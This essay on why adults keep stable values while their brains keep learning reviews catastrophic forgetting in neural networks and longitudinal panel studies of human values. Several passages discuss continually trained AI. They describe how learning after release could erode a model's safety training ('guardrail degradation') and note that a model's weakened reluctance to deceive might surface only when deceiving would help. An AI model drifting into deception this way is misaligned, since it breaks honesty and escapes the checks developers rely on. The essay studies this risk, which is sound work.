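# Why adult values stay stable while the brain keeps learning, and what this implies for continually trained AI

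## Lasting values in a brain that keeps learning

Most adults keep much the same values for decades, although the connections in their brains keep changing throughout life. Suppose a woman works as a nurse in Porto at thirty and runs a warehouse in Rotterdam at fifty. She now speaks Dutch all day, and she can no longer find a vein or recite the drug doses she once knew by heart. But her values have hardly changed. She still counts a delivery before signing for it, saves before she spends, and helps colleagues in trouble. Surveys that follow the same adults over years suggest that this stability is fairly ordinary.

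Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several explanations for this but haven't agreed on one. The question now matters to AI developers too. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents do most of their learning before release. If later systems keep learning after release, as many researchers want, the values their developers trained into them will have to survive that learning, as the nurse's did.

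### Values, attitudes and traits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as goals that a person finds desirable across situations, ranks by importance and uses as guides. He lists ten, among them security, achievement, tradition, self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself) and benevolence (care for the people one deals with every day). Everyone holds many values, and people differ in how they rank them. The nurse likes some excitement too, but she ranks it below security, so she keeps adding to her savings. A lasting value is one that roughly keeps its rank. The ranks also depend on each other. In a review of the field, Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports that when security becomes more important to someone, tradition tends to become more important too, and pleasure-seeking less so.

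An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. More than 35,000 of them also filled in a values questionnaire. Schwartz found that, in this group, people who ranked tradition and conformity high tended to disagree, while those who ranked pleasure or universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) high tended to agree. The answer to the survey question is an attitude, and the priorities that help to predict it are values. Someone whose son comes out might change their answer without ranking tradition any lower.

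Traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in a certain way, such as shyness, whereas values describe what a person thinks is important. Steinert points out that people may explain an action by a trait, but they justify it by a value. For example, someone who left a party early might explain that they are shy, while someone who stayed might justify it by saying they had given their word.

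### Synapses and weights

A synapse is the junction across which one nerve cell passes signals to another. Plasticity is the capacity of a brain to change such connections through experience, largely by strengthening some a little and weakening others. An artificial neural network has a loosely similar arrangement. Its units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. Training then consists of a very long run of gradient updates. In each update the training program measures the error in the network's output on some examples, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

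new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The error in this formula is measured only on the current examples. It doesn't account for what the network learned earlier, even though that learning is stored in the same weights. This omission causes much of the difficulty in teaching networks one thing after another.

Synapses are much less stable than the weights of an artificial neural network. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) describe how synapses constantly form and disappear even when there is nothing new to learn, yet behaviour remains stable.

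### The stability–plasticity dilemma

A learner has to change to take in anything new, but if it changes easily, it loses what it had. Stephen Grossberg (2000) says in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* that he named this problem the stability–plasticity dilemma. He gives the example that people don't fear that learning to recognise a new friend will make them forget their parents' faces.

Grossberg (1984) stated the problem earlier, in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, using the example of how adults reach for things. The link between eye and hand looks permanent, yet it adapts quickly when an adult wears prisms that invert the view. Since the link could change all along, Grossberg asks why it had not already shifted in response to the many small signals that have no bearing on whether a reach succeeds.

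Computer simulations soon showed how badly a learner can fail to keep old knowledge while learning something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it had learned them. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the first rounds, the network even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 wrong, although both sums belong to both sets.

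People forget more gradually than that. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective ("dax" with "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers lost the first list little by little. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of the same task, it lost the first list abruptly. It learned both lists easily when they mixed the two in a single course of training, so it had room for both, and the damage came from learning them one after the other. Researchers call this abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting, and in 1990 Ratcliff found it in networks of various sizes and types.

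French attributes the interference to the network storing everything it learns in a single set of weights, which also lets it generalise from old cases to new ones. Training on the ones sums moves the weights to a setting that solves those sums. Training on the twos then moves them to a setting that solves the twos, which would solve the ones as well only by luck. Researchers had expected some interference, but they were surprised that a small change in the weights could do so much harm.

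The finding needs two qualifications. First, some of the forgetting is incomplete. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that fails on every old item can often relearn the items very quickly, so it must have retained something about them, though later work found cases where no such trace remained. Second, animals may sometimes forget this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and that relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch back quickly. French thinks one reasonable interpretation is that learning the 8-second interval had completely erased what the first rats knew about the 40-second one.

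Networks have grown enormously since then but still have the problem. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, developers work around this weakness by mixing old material into new training, or by training a small set of added weights while leaving the main ones unchanged. Networks also face the other half of the dilemma. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that standard networks gradually get worse at learning anything new as training continues, and that most remedies address either this or forgetting, but not both.

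### Why values are a hard case

All of that work dealt with sums, word lists and feeding times. Extending the findings to values such as honesty or security is an inference that none of these experiments tested, and values are also harder to study than sums.

When a skill decays, the person makes errors that reveal it. If the nurse went back to a ward at fifty, she would notice within minutes that she was out of practice. She has no comparable way to tell whether she is still as honest as she was. Honesty is seriously tested only when a lie would benefit the person and would probably go unnoticed, and someone in a settled job may not face such a situation for years. According to *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), people are also rarely conscious of how their values influence everyday decisions, and become aware of those values when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense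 of another.

Asking people about their values only partly solves this problem. In the research that Steinert reviews, people usually see their own values as stable or even unchangeable, while other studies find that values do change. The psychologists Maio and Olson compare values to truisms because people seldom question them. A person's sense that her values have stayed the same is therefore weak evidence that they have. Values are also worded abstractly, so two people can both prize loyalty and mean different things by it. Presumably one person can also keep endorsing loyalty for twenty years while what she would do out of loyalty changes.

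There is also no fixed answer to check a value against. If the network forgets that 4 + 1 = 5, its answer can still be compared with the correct one. But people use their values to judge what they and others do, so when a value erodes, they lose the standard they would have used to condemn the erosion. Developers of AI systems face much the same problem. The next round of tests will reveal a loss of programming ability, but a weakened reluctance to deceive may show up only in the rare situation where deceiving someone would help.

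### Staying the same with and without learning

A value might last because the learning that could have changed it has stopped, or because learning continues and something protects the value. Observers can't tell which from steady behaviour alone, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to reproduce that stability.

The nurse learned Dutch, so her brain had not stopped learning. But the parts that support her values may have become less plastic while the rest did not. Plasticity does decline in some parts of the brain. A kitten's visual cortex, for example, is easy to reshape during an early critical period and much harder to reshape afterwards, although Grossberg cites an experiment by Pettigrew and Kasamatsu in which extra noradrenaline, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, later restored the plasticity.

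At least for recognition, a general shutdown of plasticity cannot explain adult stability, because adults keep learning new faces all their lives. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *Normal and Amnesic Learning, Recognition, and Memory by a Neural Model*, discuss networks that sort inputs into categories without a teacher. In an unrestricted environment, such networks become unstable and could lose the ability to recognise a parent's face. Gradually switching off their plasticity helps somewhat, but a model of adult recognition has to stay stable with its plasticity switched on.

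Their own model, adaptive resonance theory, does this by restricting when learning can happen. An incoming pattern activates the stored category that fits it best, and that category sends back an expectation of what the pattern should look like. If the two match closely enough, the network refines the category. If they don't, it searches for a better category, and if it finds none, it assigns the pattern to unused cells. An unfamiliar face therefore gets a new category, and the existing ones don't change. Carpenter and Grossberg proved that the model's memories stay stable in arbitrary environments. So a network can, in principle, keep learning without losing its categories of objects, but nobody has said what it would mean for an experience to "mismatch" a value.

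### How a released AI system can still learn

Developers of large language models have so far relied mostly on stopping training to keep a model's values stable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sums up the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Frozen weights stay the same after release, so a user who tells a chatbot that it did well does not change them.

A system with frozen weights can still adapt, though. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, keep the word "frozen" for systems that carry nothing over from one turn of a conversation to the next, and they count any adaptation after release as continual learning. They sort it into three levels by what changes:

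- **Context.** The system accumulates information over the turns of a single session, as any chatbot does in a long exchange, and loses it when the session ends.
- **Stored memory.** The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. The store may hold notes about a user, documents to look up or instructions for a task. The weights stay as they were, so the model resembles a person who can form no new memories but carries a good notebook.
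- **Weights.** Experience after release changes the network itself, and the change persists everywhere the altered weights are in use. The narrower term for this level is continual training.

Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, combines the levels by attaching a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that learning through context and memory is already widely used, while learning through the weights is still being researched. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a broader shift in the field, from changing only a model's weights towards also adapting everything around it, including its memory and library of skills. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on sequences of realistic tasks in *Continual Learning Bench*. They found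 that the models often read too much into what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Keeping past experience in the context worked better than using purpose-built memory systems.

Learning at any of the three levels can change how a system behaves. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "guardrail degradation" for the erosion of a system's safety properties or its alignment (how closely its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend) as it learns from use. Tests run before release cannot detect this erosion, because it happens after release.

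### The explanations, and the dispute about AI

Three explanations of the nurse's stable values could all be true at once. Her values may have set early. According to Schwartz, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. Her brain may also protect old learning, by rehearsing it during sleep and rest or by making its most important synapses harder to change. Finally, her own choices may have reinforced her values. She chose a job that rewards careful counting, and probably friends who approve of it. Schwartz observes that people's values shape their circumstances as well as being shaped by them.

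On the AI side, people disagree about whether to keep a model's weights frozen. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that tests of a frozen model stay valid, but that a model that learns aggressively from use might overwrite whatever made it safe, because no barrier separates the weights behind safety from the weights behind ability. A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong raises the same concern. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that safety measures currently have the advantage of being applied last, which they would lose if the model kept learning after release. But another, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, proposes, among other things, more robust character training (training meant to give a model chosen dispositions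 and values) that would make the model's character much harder to override, even by changing the weights directly. People who think this can work may point to the nurse, who learned for twenty years and stayed recognisably herself. Others doubt that the comparison holds, because she had a childhood, slept after each day's learning and had a say in what happened to her next, and a model in training may have nothing that serves the same purposes.

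## How stable adult values are when measured

The evidence that adults keep their values comes mainly from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart. Most of these studies draw on Schwartz's theory, so their results depend partly on how he categorizes values and asks about them.

### Schwartz's circle and questionnaires

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Achievement is next to power (status, and control over people and resources) because someone who seeks personal success will often want authority too. Both lie opposite benevolence and universalism, since pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Self-direction and stimulation (novelty and excitement) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Researchers often group the values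 more broadly, setting self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation (keeping things as they are). Hedonism, or pleasure-seeking, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 countries.

His first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 items such as "equality" and "pleasure". Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). He later developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for children, the elderly and people whose schooling did not stress abstract thinking. It describes 40 people, one of whom wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. In both questionnaires, the score for a value is the average rating of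 the items that represent it.

Some people rate nearly everything as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating across all items from their score for each value. The result measures how much a value matters to that person compared with their other values.

### Three kinds of stability

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and David rate security 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 2010, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 in 2020. The group's average has risen by two points, which is a large mean-level change. But Ana still gives security the lowest rating and David the highest, so rank-order stability, the correlation between the two dates, is a perfect 1. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the 2010 answers were no help in predicting the 2020 ones.)

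If Ana rated excitement 3 on both dates, security has overtaken excitement in her own ordering, although her place among the four hasn't changed. People who ask whether someone's values have changed probably mean this personal ordering, but most published coefficients are rank-order correlations across a group.

### What the panels found

Some of the highest figures come from a small Italian study, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016), which gave the portrait questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times, four years apart. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first gap and 0.77 over the second. Each person's own ranking of the values was also fairly stable. For three-quarters of respondents, the earlier and later rankings correlated above 0.45 over the first gap and above 0.61 over the second. Average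 importance still changed, rising for conservation, self-transcendence and power and falling for achievement.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They call value priorities "highly stable", except for conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable after that. A later paper describes the stability in the same study as moderate, so the coefficients are more informative than these labels.

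The longest of these studies to report rank-order correlations, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), analysed 1,599 people in the Netherlands who were aged 16 to 84 at the start and answered all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Correlations between one survey and the next, one to three years later, averaged 0.53, and correlations over the full 12 years averaged 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that about 65 of every 100 people who start in the top half for a value will be there at the end, compared with 50 by chance. Each person's own ordering of values was more stable, with a median correlation of 0.70 over the 12 years, though for a quarter of respondents it was below 0.47.

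Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, reanalysed the same panel. Leijen and colleagues had kept only people who never missed a survey, about 24% of the original respondents, and these people may have unusually strong social values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered an average of about three surveys each. They also grouped the questionnaire items into values differently. "Freedom", for example, counts towards self-direction in the earlier analysis and towards universalism in theirs.

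The two analyses disagree on some details, but both found that values changed slowly. Leijen and colleagues found no average change in achievement or hedonism, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu found achievement falling and hedonism rising slightly. The fastest average change Smallenbroek and Stanciu found was in universalism, which rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, a pace that would add up to a fifth of a standard deviation in a decade. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread.)

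Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that about half of the variation in scores was within individuals, from one survey to another, and the other half was between people. They take this as evidence that values keep changing in adulthood, and cite a 2019 review by Schuster and colleagues in support of the same view. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much of the variation within individuals reflects real change in their values.

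### How measurement error lowers the figures

The nurse might rate security 6 on a calm Monday and 5 on a tiring Friday without having changed her mind. Such fluctuations change the ranking of people with similar scores, which lowers the correlation between two surveys even if nobody's values have changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report an average correlation of 0.75 between surveys of the same people taken only six weeks apart. Few people can have changed their values in that time, so most of the gap between 0.75 and 1 is presumably measurement error.

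The Dutch data show the same thing. The average correlation was 0.53 over one year and almost exactly the same over three years. If real change had lowered the correlation to 0.53 in one year and continued at that pace, it would have fallen to about 0.15 after three years (0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53).

To separate error from change, researchers treat the observed correlation as a product:

observed correlation = true stability × reliability

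Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A single correlation can't give both unknowns, but correlations over a short and a long interval can, if the rate of change is roughly constant. The psychology blog Replication Index works this through for a study that Kelly published in 1955. Kelly had questioned engaged couples about their values in the 1930s and questioned them again twenty years later. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over twenty. If *s* is the stability over a single year, then:

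0.75 = *s* × reliability

0.60 = *s*²⁰ × reliability

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *s*¹⁹ = 0.80, so *s* is about 0.988 and reliability is about 0.76. True stability over twenty years is then 0.60 ÷ 0.76, or 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.45 for social values, the least stable of the six that Kelly measured, and between 0.64 and 0.72 for the other four. Kelly's participants were a selective group and lived through the Second World War between the two surveys, so the exact figures may not apply to other groups.

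This arithmetic turns the average 12-year correlation of 0.44 reported by Leijen and colleagues into about 0.8. A more cautious correction uses their own reliability figures, which measure how well the items for one value agree on a single day. Those figures average about 0.69, and dividing by them gives a 12-year stability of about 0.65. The first estimate is higher because the Replication Index method counts anything that fades within a year as error, including moods and passing worries, while agreement between items on one day can't detect such things. The two estimates imply that between 72 and 80 of every 100 people who start in the top half for a value would still be there twelve years later.

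Much of the within-person variation that Smallenbroek and Stanciu found is probably error or short-lived fluctuation too. In their model, each person's own steady trend over the years accounted for only 1 to 2% of the total variation.

Correction improves the estimate for a group but cannot identify which people really changed. The nurse's answer might move from 6 to 5 because she had grown more adventurous or because she was tired.

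### Spans of several decades

Personality traits have been tracked over fifty years, and the evidence for their stability is weaker. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers 1,795 Americans gave in adolescence with their answers fifty years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. On each trait, between 20% and 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could plausibly explain.

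This interval begins in adolescence, when personality is less stable than it later becomes, so we can't use the result to tell how much someone changes between thirty and eighty. The result also concerns traits rather than values. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) measured both in a panel that began with 864 American adults. Over three years, correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 for values and from 0.68 to 0.84 for traits. Values are therefore either slightly less stable than traits or slightly harder to measure, and these findings give no reason to think they would have been more stable than traits over fifty years.

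### Opposed values move in opposite directions

Other values besides security and tradition also tend to move together. Longitudinal studies in several countries have found that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. In the study by Vecchione and colleagues, changes in the ten values also followed the pattern of Schwartz's circle. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts* describes a temporary shift of this kind. During missions to the International Space Station, astronauts' ratings of power rose and then declined, while their ratings of benevolence fell and then recovered.

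Part of this pattern could be an artefact of scoring. Once researchers subtract each person's average rating, one value can rise only if others fall. But the subtraction doesn't determine which ones fall, so it can't explain why the values on the opposite side of the circle fall most. A plausible reason is that someone who starts giving more time to ambition has less left for other people. If so, the links between values help keep each one stable, because it can't easily change much on its own.

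*Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tracked the attitudes of 1,044 Dutch people to euthanasia, income equality, marriage and foreigners from 2008 to 2020. Changes in people's values affected their attitudes, and vice versa. Both effects were small, but values seemed to influence attitudes more than attitudes influenced values.

### Whether the answers match conduct

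All these figures come from what people say about themselves. Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which 90 students divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35 to 43% in the other groups. Outside the laboratory, earlier research usually found weak to moderate links between values and behaviour, according to *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022). That study found stronger links among people who consider a value very important, but it also relied on people's own reports of what they did.

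According to *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, acquaintances' ratings of a person's values are as stable over three years as the person's own ratings. This makes it less likely that self-reports are stable merely because people repeat a flattering description of themselves, but acquaintances may also hold on to an old impression. None of these studies observed the same people's conduct over many years.

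Broad scores can also hide change. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports on a survey of 80,814 people by Gvirtz and colleagues. Within conformity, older respondents cared more than younger ones about respect but less about behaving properly, and the two differences partly cancelled out in the overall score. The survey compared people of different ages, but changes within one person could cancel out in the same way.

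### Whose values are most stable

Stability depends partly on age. Leijen and colleagues found that people born between 1980 and 1992, who were about 21 on average when the study began, had the least stable values. Their 12-year rank-order correlations averaged 0.34, compared with 0.47 for people born between 1946 and 1964. The younger group had only 106 people, but Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found that average values changed up to about age 40 in two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years.

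Stability also depends on how much a value matters to the person. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. Strong personality traits were no more stable than weak ones.

Values related to ethics change slowly on average. Thalmayer and colleagues found that as people aged, they became less inclined to put their own interests above everything else, but a shift of one standard deviation would take about 52 years.

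For adults past their twenties, true rank-order stability is probably around 0.65 to 0.8 over a decade or so, and often about 0.7 over twenty years. At that level, most people stay recognisably themselves, but a sizeable minority could change a lot. The estimate is based on data from a handful of rich, mostly Western countries, and beyond twenty years it depends largely on extrapolation.

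## Whether values settle in youth or stay open for life

Adults' values could be stable because adults have become hard to change, or because most adults experience little that would change a person of any age. Social scientists have argued about this for decades, mostly using surveys of political and social attitudes, which go back further than surveys of values. Most of the evidence below is therefore about attitudes, and applying it to values is an inference.

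### Two accounts and two variants

According to the impressionable-years account, people form their basic outlook in late adolescence and early adulthood and mostly keep it. Visser and Krosnick's *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* describes the reasoning. Young adults vote, work full time and deal with public institutions for the first time. They know little about these things, so they have little resistance to new arguments. As they learn more and settle among people who agree with them, their views become harder to change. This account also explains how a country's opinions can shift while few individuals change their minds, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

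According to the lifelong-openness account, a fifty-year-old is as ready to change as a twenty-year-old but has less occasion to. Someone who has had the same job, spouse and neighbours for fifteen years has met few challenges to her outlook, so its stability tells us little about how she would respond to one. Visser and Krosnick make the same point about method, that an attitude's stability depends on both how open the person is and how often the attitude is challenged. Young adults, who are leaving home and changing jobs, probably meet more challenges.

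The first account has two variants. Under the increasing-persistence hypothesis, openness declines gradually throughout life, with no cut-off. Under the life-stages hypothesis, openness falls after youth, stays low in middle age and rises again in old age, when friends die, people leave their old roles and it becomes harder to think of counterarguments.

### People followed for decades

The best-known evidence for the impressionable years comes from Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied its students in the 1930s. Most came from well-off, conservative families, and many of their teachers were liberal. In a mock presidential election in 1936, 62% of first-year students chose the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of third- and fourth-years. Each year group contained different students, but Newcomb also followed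 individuals through college and saw the same shift in them.

Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb questioned the women again in 1984 and published the results in 1991. About three-quarters had favoured the Democrat, Walter Mondale, in the 1984 presidential election, while most college-educated women of their age preferred Ronald Reagan. So the women had moved away from their parents' politics at around twenty and kept their new views for nearly fifty years. But the study can't show that they had become unable to change. Many had married and befriended people who shared their politics, which may have kept them liberal.

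David Sears and Carolyn Funk (1999) covered a later stretch of life, using a long-running study of Californians whom researchers had picked as children for their high IQs. Their party loyalties and ideology were both very stable between 1940, when they were about thirty, and 1977, when most were near or past retirement. These people were also unusually well educated, and the study has no younger group to compare them with.

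*Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) compared age groups using American election surveys that questioned the same people more than once, and corrected for measurement error. Attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25 and more stable in every older group. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than the middle-aged, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to more random error, not more real change. The results fit a sharp drop in openness to change after youth better than a gradual decline.

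The German panels that Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed suggest that values gradually become less changeable with age. In the larger panel, which covered 7,833 people from the general population, the rank-order correlation for conservation values was 0.46 from age 21 to 23. It was 0.72 from age 42 to 46, even though that interval was twice as long. Other values also became more stable, though not always steadily. Average values changed most between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties, later than the impressionable-years account would suggest. Among people without a degree, self-enhancement fell over 26 years from 3.21 to 2.86 on a four-point scale, about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

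Part of this change may come from how the survey measured values. Its conservation score combined the importance of a happy partnership and of having children, so a rise in the late twenties might mean only that people were starting families. But conservation also rose in the smaller panel, which followed 242 peace activists from about age 28 and asked them about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. The activists' openness to change dipped slightly during their thirties and returned to its starting level by their mid-forties. These values don't seem fixed after youth, though they changed slowly.

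### Tests that give everyone the same experience

Long panels can't separate openness to change from opportunities to change, so some researchers have tried to measure or control what people experience. Tom Tyler and Regina Schuller (1991) asked people about their attitudes and about experiences that might have changed those attitudes. Young adults reported some of these experiences more often, but how good or bad an experience was was most strongly linked to later attitudes among older people. Tyler and Schuller took this as a sign that older adults were, if anything, more open.

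This is some of the better evidence for lifelong openness, but Visser and Krosnick point out that people's attitudes may have shaped the experiences they reported, rather than the reverse. Someone who expects to be treated badly may provoke it, or may remember a neutral encounter as a bad one. If older people do this more, they will seem more open to change than they are.

Visser and Krosnick avoided this problem by giving people of all ages the same challenge over the telephone:

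- In 1996 they asked 1,511 American adults whether the United States should intervene in an imaginary war, and then whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. About 46% said they would.
- In a 1986 survey of 1,113 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, interviewers asked about four policies on race and followed each answer with an argument against it. Some 73% said they would change their minds on at least one policy.
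- The third survey asked 505 people in Ohio whether global warming would be good or bad. A random half gave their opinion only after working through its possible consequences, and this half was about 16 percentage points more likely to say "bad".

In all three surveys, the youngest and oldest adults changed most, as the life-stages hypothesis predicts, but the differences were modest. According to the equation fitted to the first survey, the share of people willing to change falls by about 15 percentage points between ages 18 and 60, then rises by about five points by people's late eighties, staying above 40% throughout.

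One explanation for this pattern comes from three further studies in the same paper. Compared with younger and older adults, middle-aged people considered their attitudes more important, felt more certain of them and thought they knew more about the issues. Henry and Sears (2009) found a similar rise and fall for one set of racial attitudes, which were largely formed by voting age, became firmer through adulthood and grew less coherent late in life.

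But telling an interviewer "I'd change my mind" doesn't show a lasting change of mind, let alone a change in values. The first two surveys included no follow-up to see whether people still held the new view even a week later. The third compared two groups at a single moment, so it couldn't show a lasting change either. The rise in susceptibility to persuasion in old age also conflicts with Krosnick's earlier finding with Alwin that only measurement error had increased. Both results could be right if older people are easier to persuade but fewer people try to persuade them.

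News events that everyone hears about allow a similar comparison. *Opening "Openness to Change"* used the Watergate scandal to test whether young adults reacted more strongly than older ones when exposure was held constant. They did, which suggests that young people give new information more weight, as well as encountering more of it. The effect may be limited to broad loyalties. In *How Impressionable Were the Younger Reagan Cohorts?*, Cook found that the Reagan years had an unusually large effect on young people's party loyalty, ideology and approval of Reagan, but not on most of their specific policy opinions. Values are also broad, so they may form similarly, though neither study measured them.

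### Lasting updates or a return to baseline

Someone who answers a survey question differently this year may have changed her mind for good, or she may go back to her old answer next time. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, modeled both possibilities. In the active-updating model, each answer is the previous one plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so a change lasts until something else alters it. In the settled-dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and events push her answers away from it only temporarily.

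Two surveys can't tell the models apart, but three can. Suppose the nurse rates security 4 in 2010 and 6 in 2012. If she has updated, the best guess for 2014 is 6, because the 2010 answer is out of date. If she has a settled baseline, the best guess is 5, the average of the two, because either answer could have been the unusual one. Kiley and Vaisey express this as:

expected third answer = *a* + *b* × [*w* × second answer + (1 − *w*) × first answer]

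Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one. The weight *w* matters most. It is 0.5 if everyone returns to a settled baseline, and it moves towards 1 as more of the change lasts.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman who had been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all 257 had a settled baseline, about half (129) should have given the new answer again in the third survey. If all had updated, nearly all of them should have. In fact, 147 did.

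Kiley and Vaisey subtract 129 from 147 and conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change. This probably counts only half of them. If *x* people changed for good and the other 257 − *x* were equally likely to give either answer, then:

*x* + (257 − *x*) ÷ 2 = 147

This gives *x* = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that lasting change occurs in less than 1% of people for most questions, and less than 5% for all of them. Their estimates for other questions may need doubling too, but they would still be small.

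For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, the data fitted the settled-dispositions model with no sign of lasting change. The other 108 showed some updating, mostly weak, and for most questions *w* was between 0.5 and 0.6. No question fitted a pure updating model, but measurement error would have hidden such a fit. Random errors don't last, so they look like temporary changes and pull *w* towards 0.5.

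The results by age only partly support the impressionable-years account. Of the 108 questions with some updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent age difference and 86 did not. Younger people made more of the lasting changes on most of those 22, but the older group changed more on eight. All evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30 on whether people can be trusted and on whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. The survey left out anyone under 18, so it can't show when the settled views had formed.

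Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians, including President Obama, were coming out in support of gay marriage. Views on legalising marijuana were also shifting across the country, but Kiley and Vaisey think this was mainly because younger people were replacing older ones. The gay-rights result is what we would expect if values stay open for life, because adults of all ages changed their views when circumstances changed enough, and kept the new ones.

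### Disagreement over how much adults change

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a method that uses all three answers, rather than only testing how well the first two predict the third. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, while 13% were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel, and all three were about habits or possessions rather than opinions: whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home or went to bars. Vaisey and Kiley warn, however, that settled attitudes may change permanently if circumstances change.

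Four years is a short time to look for slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar things. In Lersch's model, each person has their own starting level and steady trend, with temporary ups and downs around it. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that this model fitted best for 297 of the measures (69%), the settled model for 112 (26%), and the updating model for none. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although the changes are small compared with the differences between people.

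Replying to Lersch, Edelmann and colleagues argue that asking whether people change at all has become unhelpful, since a large enough survey will nearly always find some change. They put the change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. To measure how much change matters, they set aside random fluctuation and divided the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and steady trends within each person. Across 609 questions from seven panels, the trends made up about 9% of the total for a typical question and never more than 26%.

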